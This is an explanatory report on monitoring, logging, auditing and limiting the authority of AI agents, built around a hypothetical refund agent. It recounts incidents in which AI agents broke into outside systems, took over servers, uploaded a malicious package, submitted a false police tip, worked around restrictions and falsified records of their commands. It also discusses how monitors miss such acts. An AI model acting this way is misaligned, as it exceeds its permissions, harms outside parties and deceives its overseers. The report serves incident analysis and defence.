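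The retailer could not apply such a rule to every alarm. The monitor that flags 1 per cent of harmless runs raises about 104 alarms a day, and stopping the agent for 30 minutes each time would add up to 52 hours of pauses per day. The retailer could instead hold only the refund in question, which would delay one customer by half an hour. It could then stop the agent only for alarms very unlikely to have an innocent explanation, such as one raised by an export of the customer list during a refund run.

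Stopping the agents also took longer than deciding to stop them. On 19 July, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in the hours between the alarm and the first attempt to halt the test. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything running on that family of research models. Six days later, they found and shut down one more version.

### Anthropic's searches of old transcripts

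OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its own security tests and began searching their records. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three at first, and neither had noticed anything.

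PyPI's security software, an outside system, had reacted much faster, removing the malicious package about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded it. By then, 15 systems had installed it. Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own search.

To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents.

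SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the January run. The agent, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its own test target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test kept the run going. The agent then broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information. The run ended only when it had used up its computing budget. The attempts to quit were the first sign of trouble, and apparently nobody saw them. An operator can easily detect such attempts by giving the agent a way to stop and alerting a person whenever the agent uses it.

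Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that this scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is weak evidence that the scan misses few incidents. A scan with only a 47 per cent chance of catching each one would still find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it designed the scan. The first stage looked only for internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that did damage inside the company's own network.

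All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company, Irregular. In August OpenAI disclosed that its models had also broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, after being given internet access by mistake, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The site had the same name as the fictional company in the test, as in one of Anthropic's cases. An operator that learns of an incident at another of its supplier's customers should therefore search its own records, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure.

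If the retailer has kept the traces, it could search its old refunds in two stages. At 105 a day, it would expect about 38,000 refunds to a different card among a year's 3.65 million runs. A simple program could pick these out, and a model could then read their traces for suspicious stories. Staff could phone the account holders in the most doubtful cases.

### A false tip to the police

In October Anthropic disclosed several less serious incidents, some of which happened while its staff were using Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around a fee or an access restriction to reach data.

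One of the agents, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip. According to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the agent's instructions forbade it to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, among other things, but did not forbid submitting forms.

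The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This prevented most of the harm but also removed a chance of early discovery, since a detective who followed up might have found that no witness existed.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. This date is less certain than the others because it comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on a small news site that cites a local television station. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms. That was 81 days after the tip, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

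Anthropic reports that these incidents had minimal effect and considers them much less serious than the break-ins. But it has cut off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The tip would have been hard to catch with the methods described so far. It broke no explicit rule, and a baseline for an agent that carries out tasks on random web pages would probably include many submitted forms. A monitor that compared the form's text with what the agent could know would have had a better chance, because the agent claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene.

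### Comparing the delays

| Incident | Harm began | Operator recognised it | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alarm about other activity, then contact with the victim |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | Up to 3 or 4 months | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 6 to 8 months | Collecting transcripts for METR |
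| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September, reportedly | 72 days | Test logs |

The operator's own monitoring did not identify the harm to outsiders while it was happening in any of these cases. The delay was shortest where the victim had noticed the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days after it began, and four days before OpenAI understood its part in it. But an operator can't rely on victims to notice. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed, and neither had the police.

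Five fraudulent refunds a day, at €180 each, would cost the retailer €900 a day, or €8,100 over a nine-day delay and €64,800 over 72 days. The account holder is in the same position as Hugging Face and may notice first, when they get an email about a refund they never requested. The retailer should make sure that the account holder's complaint reaches someone who can stop the agent. If it goes to the refund agent, or to a queue that nobody reads for a month, the retailer loses what may be its fastest warning.

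### Monitors rerun on past incidents

Both companies later ran newer monitors on the records of their incidents, to see whether these would have helped.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: current monitor of reasoning text | Would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: automatic review of actions in Codex | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
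| Anthropic: new live blocking monitors | Catch the behaviour reliably |
| Anthropic: cyber classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Anthropic: action classifier in Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Anthropic: new after-the-fact monitors of reasoning text | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning. The blocking monitors caught it, so using both types would have protected an operator from this mistake.

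OpenAI's claim about the page is plausible, but an earlier page would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. The company had already received the alarm of 27 June and found the damage to its server on 5 July, more than a day before the break-in. Another warning would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test in response. The rule that staff must pause when in doubt may therefore matter more than the new monitor.

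Long incidents also make monitors look good, because each harmful action is another chance to raise an alarm. If a monitor has a 10 per cent chance of flagging each harmful action, independently of the others, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm in a run with 50 harmful actions (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The same monitor would miss the headphone refund nine times out of ten, because the refund contains only one harmful action. The refund took eleven seconds, compared with between 10 and 34 hours of active work per run in Anthropic's incidents.

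Hindsight is also a problem, because the companies knew what had happened when they chose and improved these monitors. OpenAI acknowledges that this knowledge has made its searches of old reasoning text better at finding this kind of behaviour. Neither company gives a false-alarm rate for these results.

The retailer can reduce the problem by setting aside some of its known frauds before anyone works on a new monitor, then testing the finished monitor on those frauds and on a few thousand ordinary refunds. It should set aside the most recent frauds, since thieves change their methods.

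### Which incidents become public

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* (METR, 2026) is a wider collection of cases where an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. It had 44 entries by June. METR grades each by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and by what it did to avoid detection. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

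None of the 44 agents managed to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to tamper with records, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. These findings are encouraging, but they partly reflect how people find incidents, since a case in which an agent erased the evidence would probably not be in the collection. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

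The collection also depends on who publishes. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, because Anthropic may search harder or publish more, and an operator that never searches its traces has no incidents to report.

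Even a detailed account leaves out what the company prefers not to discuss or has promised to keep confidential. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request, which makes it hard for outsiders to check that the effects were minimal. OpenAI doesn't explain why its staff let the run continue in June, although that decision matters more to other operators than most of the technical details. Both companies have given METR access for an outside investigation.

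### From security tests to ordinary work

Anthropic believes that the behaviour seen in its break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the agent to carry out a cyberattack. There are good reasons to agree, since the agents' task was to break into something and they ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also let some of its agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and it had trained the research model to be highly persistent. In a later version of the test, giving models the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial coding agent could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99 per cent.

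The test results are also a poor guide to how often agents would do harm elsewhere. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it with internet access deliberately switched on. Neither rate is a sensible forecast for the refund agent, which would cause an incident every two or three days at the first rate and about 2,000 a day at the second.

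Newer models still misbehave in tests, but less often. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on a real network.

Milder versions of the same behaviour occur in everyday work. METR believes most of its 24 public cases happened during real use. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The agents given unsolvable ExploitGym tasks also did this, as did the agent that could not end its run in January. A refund agent could work around a restriction without any hacking skill.

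Ordinary operators are probably even more likely to make the same human mistakes. A retailer's staff can also understand an alarm correctly and decide to let the agent continue, or repair a broken tool without asking why the agent misused it. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many agent researchers, yet took between nine days and several months to recognise these incidents. A retailer that relies on someone happening to look at the right trace should expect to take at least as long.

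## Logs and outside audits

Months after a harmful run, the log may be the only remaining record of it. The operator's staff can fill some gaps from memory, but outside investigators, auditors and regulators usually cannot. The log therefore needs enough detail for them to work out what the agent did, on whose behalf and with what effect.

### One entry for the headphone refund

The table shows an invented log entry for the call that paid the thief, alongside the closest equivalents in OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does. A "span" is OpenTelemetry's term for the record of one operation.

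| What to record | Entry | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11:02:11.204 UTC | Start and end of the span |
| Run and step | Run 83102, step 5 | Trace and span numbers, `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Agent version | Refund agent, release 14, with policy text 9 | `gen_ai.agent.id` |
| Model version | Exact name and release of the model | `gen_ai.request.model` |
| Instruction | Customer's message asking for the money on a new card | Message text, if the operator switches this on |
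| Tool call | `issue_refund(58377, €180, card 9032)` | Span named `execute_tool issue_refund` |
| Result | Success | Status of the span |
| Acting for | Account 20931, signed in with a password | No agent attribute |
| Approval | None; not required up to €200 | No agent attribute |
| Effect elsewhere | €180 sent, payment company's reference 7Q-5520 | No agent attribute |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* mention that an agent might carry out financial transactions. But Axiom's *Manual instrumentation*, a software company's guide to the conventions, lists only four attributes for agents: an identifier, a name, a description and a conversation number. The retailer would have to add its own fields for the last three rows and explain them to any auditor. The standard names may also change, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client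 AI spans* are still marked "Development".

An outsider can use the account number to find the real customer and the payment reference to find a record that the agent cannot alter. The approval field shows that nobody checked the payment and why the rules allowed that.

Agents sometimes falsify their own records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts from the break-in at Hugging Face. In roughly 7 per cent of them, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot.

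The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available, so they estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

### Making later changes visible

Anyone with administrator rights can edit an ordinary log file. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had such rights on the servers that held their message board, and OpenAI copied the messages for the investigators on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but they could not rule it out.

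A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find different data that gives it too. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Suppose an employee changes card 9032 to card 2286 in entry 5 to hide the mistake. The hash of entry 5 no longer matches. If the employee corrects that hash, the hash of entry 6 no longer matches, and so on up to the latest entry.

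But an employee who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, which takes a computer a few seconds for a million entries. The new chain will be consistent, so the change can be detected only if someone outside the retailer's control, such as an auditor or the payment company, has kept a copy of the original chain's latest hash. The retailer can share this hash freely because it reveals nothing about customers.

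At six entries per run, the refund agent writes 60,000 entries a day, or 2,500 an hour. If the retailer sends out its latest hash every hour, someone could still rewrite up to 2,500 recent entries undetected. A hash chain also doesn't prevent false entries or reveal actions that nobody logged.

An outsider can look for missing entries by comparing the log with a separate record. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The retailer's auditor could do the same with 100 refunds from the payment company's records. If all 100 appear in the agent's log, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent are missing. That could still be 300 refunds a day, so it would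 be better to have a program check every refund against the log.

Checking a single entry against the latest hash of a chain takes a lot of data, because the auditor also needs every later entry. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, needs much less. With eight entries, the retailer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one. The auditor keeps a copy of this last hash, called the root.

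To prove that entry 5 is in the log, the retailer supplies the entry and three hashes:

1. The auditor hashes entry 5 and combines the result with the hash of entry 6.
2. The auditor combines that result with the hash that covers entries 7 and 8.
3. The auditor combines that result with the hash that covers entries 1 to 4, and compares the outcome with the root.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes about 640 bytes. The retailer can use it to show one refund to an account holder or a bank without disclosing anyone else's.

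### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, but it does not prescribe hash chains. It divides the duties between the provider (roughly the developer) and the deployer (the operator).

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
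| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months; if the system may pose a risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days |

The reporting deadline in Article 73 falls to ten days if someone has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report and add to it later. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

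Under the EU AI Act, whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does. Article 6 covers AI that is a product or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. This includes many medical devices. The article also covers listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

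The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because refunds are not on the list. If the retailer also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, it would be assessing their creditworthiness, which is on the list.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

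Six months of logs may be too little. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and was discovered in August, when an operator that kept logs only for the six-month minimum could already have deleted the evidence. Reporting deadlines don't shorten this delay because they start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider that takes 72 days to notice an incident still has up to 15 more days to report it. Monitoring duties should encourage faster detection, but they set no time limit for it.

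Two technical standards are meant to supply more detail on Article 12. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC 24970) describes common requirements and an information model for recording events. Its European companion is CEN/CLC's *prEN 18229-1*. ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, but neither standard had been finished by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The draft for adoption in Europe (ISO/IEC, 2025) is planned for publication in June 2027, and *prEN 18229-1* is due in May 2027. If both arrive on time, providers will have about six months to apply them before the first deadline.

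Some sectors already have stricter rules. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose by contract, requires shops that handle card data to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. Each entry must record the user, the time, the type of event, whether it succeeded, where it came from and what it affected. US securities brokers must keep many records for three or six years under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4. They can either store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail of every change and deletion.

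### How much to log and how closely to watch

The retailer could log everything, but Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, argue that this becomes impractical for large operators. In their example, a bank whose agents verify new clients would have to store and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call, but other companies hold much of this data and do not share it. Checking all of it with AI would add to the cost, and people would still have to judge the alerts.

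Srikumar leads safety work at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups. The Partnership proposes more monitoring where failures would be more serious or harder to reverse. For the refund agent, this might look as follows.

| Action | If it goes wrong | Log | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the policy | No direct effect | Short entry with the policy version | A sample of runs, afterwards |
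| Refund the purchase card | The retailer can ask a known customer to repay | Full entry | A program, before payment |
| Refund another card | The money is probably gone | Full entry and the conversation | A person, before payment |

If a full trace takes 20 kilobytes, a year of refund runs fills 73 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to store. Reading the traces costs far more when the runs are long. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model time in six days, or around $300 per transcript, though some of this went on analysing the message board.

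Srikumar and Nguyen point to two ways of saving money. The first is to log only a sample, as network engineers often do, such as one data packet in 1,000. This would work badly for refunds, because a sample of one run in 1,000 would include one of the five daily frauds about every 200 days. The second, checking in two stages, suits the retailer better. Anthropic used it to cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent, and Claude Code's action classifier works in much the same way.

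Privacy is a better reason for the retailer to limit its log, and Chan and colleagues also worried about it. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared trace format that specifies from the start what operators record, who can read it and for how long.

Deleting an entry that contains personal data would break a hash chain, so the retailer can store the customer's message separately and put only its hash in the log. It can then delete the message after a year and leave the chain intact. It should add a long random number to each item before hashing, and delete that number along with the item. Otherwise anyone could recover the last four digits of a card by trying all 10,000 possibilities. A yes-or-no field recording whether the money went back to the purchase card could stay in the log for longer, because it reveals little about the customer but would still help find old frauds.

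### Six days at OpenAI

A complete log is of little use to the public if only the company that ran the agent can read it. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that no law required OpenAI to publish as much as it did about the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its main findings. It also let Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research investigate how the agents had behaved.

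OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, such as which models took part and whether they concealed their actions. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems. The investigators therefore could not assess why staff let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June, although that date fell within the period.

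The visit was meant to last two days. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that this left gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any contact with the main message board. They expanded and revised their report considerably after each return visit, so the choice of sample mattered.

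METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but it could not search the company's systems directly. It also could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. METR took no payment apart from free model time.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning text, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

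Even on these terms, the investigation corrected the accepted explanation of the break-in. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their work. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data, another invented differences between two datasets, and a third failed to make clear that a code change it described was malicious. Another agent, asked to review that last case, suggested that the first account might have been too harsh. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies from the agents but are not confident that they would have detected them.

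The investigators also worried that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge that this worry affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, commenters praised the investigators but objected to the terms of the investigation. One asked why nobody independent was examining the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own servers. Another argued that a report cannot be independent if the company under investigation can redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators again. This commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making such access compulsory after serious incidents.

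The narrow scope seems a bigger problem than the redactions, because readers know roughly where OpenAI removed something but cannot tell what the excluded questions would have revealed.

### Evaluators who stay

Longer arrangements could cover more than one incident. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as four groups that would work inside OpenAI.

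The terms differ considerably. The table draws on the accounts above, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed scope | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
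| Company's control over publication | No veto, but can require redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR has already published one report under its arrangement with Anthropic, about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The evaluators write in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could share their broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and lists the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know they are taking much of the report on trust.

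The restriction on Transluce matters because an internal-only model carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could not publish the result. It would give the full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them without telling the public.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a different restriction on Apollo, which cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly how redactions or refusals limited its conclusions.

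OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but also concludes that the programme falls short of the promise. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication. This is common practice for security flaws, but it also lets a company announce the fix along with the problem.

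Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the whole approach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

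Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The promise not to veto reports addresses part of the criticism, but it gives METR no legal power. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

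The agreement does not cover businesses that only use these companies' models, so if the retailer wants an outside audit, it has to arrange one itself. But it can choose better terms than OpenAI offered. It could let the auditor draw its own sample from the payment company's records, ask any question about the refund agent, and report directly to the board instead of to the team that runs the agent.

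## Limits on the authority given to agents

An auditor who follows the headphone refund through the log will want to know who allowed the agent to pay €180. The answer depends on how the retailer gave the agent access to its refund system. The quickest way is to let the agent use an employee's login, but the log will then show that the employee made the payment. A safer way is to give the agent its own identity and a credential that states what the agent may do, on whose behalf and for how long.

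### Borrowed logins and separate identities

People often give agents their own passwords, according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards agency. Others give them API keys, fixed codes that let anyone who has them use a service. Both are convenient for a trial, but they make an agent hard to limit or stop.

| | Employee's login | Own identity and short-lived credential |
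|---|---|---|
| Name on the payment | Employee | Employee and agent |
| Permitted actions | Everything the employee may do | Refunds only |
| Limits | The employee's own | €200, one customer |
| Expiry | When someone changes the password | After ten minutes |
| Effect of cutting off access | Employee is locked out too | Only the agent stops |

The first row shows the difference between impersonation and delegation, as defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. Under impersonation, the receiving service cannot distinguish the agent from the person, whereas under delegation the agent keeps its own identity and openly acts for the person. Even a narrow, short-lived credential can hide the agent, so the retailer has to ask explicitly for both the agent's name and the person's.

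*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do. A service that trusts the company vouching for these identities can check all three. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes standard fields for the agent's type, model, version, provider and instance. These would help a retailer find every refund made by a faulty release of its agent.

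### A ten-minute permission to refund

OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. A program using OAuth shows a service what it is allowed to do by presenting a piece of data called a token. An extension called token exchange lets a program trade one token for another, usually one that allows less.

The customer can ask for a refund but has no authority to pay one, so the authority in this example comes from the retailer's refund manager. When the headphone request arrives, the exchange works as follows:

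1. The program that runs the agent sends a request to the authorisation server, which issues the retailer's tokens. The request contains a token for the refund manager and another for the refund agent, and it names the service and the action.
2. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that the manager allows this agent to act. The manager's token can include a field called `may_act` for this purpose.
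3. The server applies the retailer's policy, then signs and returns a new token.
4. The program attaches the new token to the agent's refund call.
5. The refund service checks the token before it pays.

The program should take the account number from the customer's sign-in, not from the model. Otherwise a persuasive message could lead the agent to request a token for someone else's account.

| Field | Content | Meaning |
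|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Retailer's authorisation server | Who issued the token |
| `sub` | Refund manager | Whose authority the agent uses |
| `act` | Refund agent | Who is acting |
| `aud` | Refund service | Where the token works |
| `scope` | `refund` | Permitted action |
| Retailer's own fields | Account 20931; €200 in total | Limits |
| `exp` | 11:12:04 | Ten minutes after issue |

The retailer itself has to define the fields for the account and the amount, because the standard leaves these to each deployment. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions than a simple list of actions.

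The refund service first checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token names this service, this agent and this action. It then checks that order 58377 belongs to account 20931 and that the €180 refund is within the €200 limit. The service must also keep a running total of spending for each token, since the token does not change when the agent spends money.

Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. The retailer can prevent this with Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which NIST also recommends. The sender then has to prove with every call that it holds a secret key, which a thief with only the token cannot do.

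### Passing on less authority

Suppose the refund agent delegates delivery-charge refunds to a helper agent, which needs authority to refund at most €20 for at most two minutes. The refund agent sends the authorisation server its own token and the helper's identity token, and requests a new token with these limits. The helper uses the new token and never receives the refund agent's €200 token. The new token still names the refund manager as the source of the authority, and lists the helper as the current actor and the refund agent as an earlier one.

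Token exchange does not itself guarantee that the second token is narrower than the first. The retailer has to write that rule into its server:

helper's limit = the smallest of: the amount requested, the amount the refund agent has left, the helper's own maximum

If the refund agent has already paid €180 and requests €50 for the helper, the helper can get no more than €20. The same rule should apply to the expiry time. Singapore's framework for agents also extends the principle to people, so that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*.

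A spending limit on each helper agent does not limit what the agents spend together. Exchanging a token for a new one normally leaves the original valid, so a refund agent that has spent none of its €200 limit could obtain €200 tokens for five helpers and keep its own. The six agents could then pay out €1,200. The refund service should therefore count all their payments towards a single total of €200, which requires the original token and every token obtained from it to carry the same reference number.

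The list of earlier actors is useful to an investigator, but the standard forbids services from basing access decisions on it. If the retailer distrusts an agent earlier in the chain, its authorisation server has to refuse the exchange. In the draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that companies have no common rules for preserving and checking such a chain over several exchanges, and propose six ways to do it. McGuinness (2026), in the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to describe the actors in different kinds of token.

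Every exchange also needs a request to the authorisation server. A macaroon, a type of token from 2014, avoids this by letting its holder add restrictions alone. The holder computes a new signature from the old one and passes on only the new one:

new signature = H(old signature, "at most €20")

H is a hash function, as in the log's hash chain. The helper cannot remove the restriction because that would require the old signature. The refund service shares a secret key with the issuer, so it can recompute every signature, starting with the first, and check the result.

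### Why a revoked permission can still work

Suppose the retailer discovers the theft at 11:05 and revokes the agent's access. The authorisation server stops issuing tokens, but the refund service checks signatures and expiry times without contacting that server, so it will accept the token issued at 11:02:04 until 11:12:04. A helper's token may also remain valid. Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging one token for another creates no lasting link between them, so revoking the first does not automatically revoke the second.

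*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls revocation in chains of delegation "largely unsolved". Revocation is hardest with tokens like macaroons, because holders can make restricted copies that the authorisation server has no record of.

The retailer can still limit the damage by issuing tokens that expire sooner. It starts about seven runs a minute, so about 70 ten-minute tokens are valid at any moment. If each allows €200, the agent could pay out up to €14,000 after the retailer revokes its access. One-minute tokens would reduce that maximum to €1,400. South also suggests limiting the number of operations per token. If each token allowed only one refund and every run ended in a refund within ten seconds, only about one valid token would be unused at any moment.

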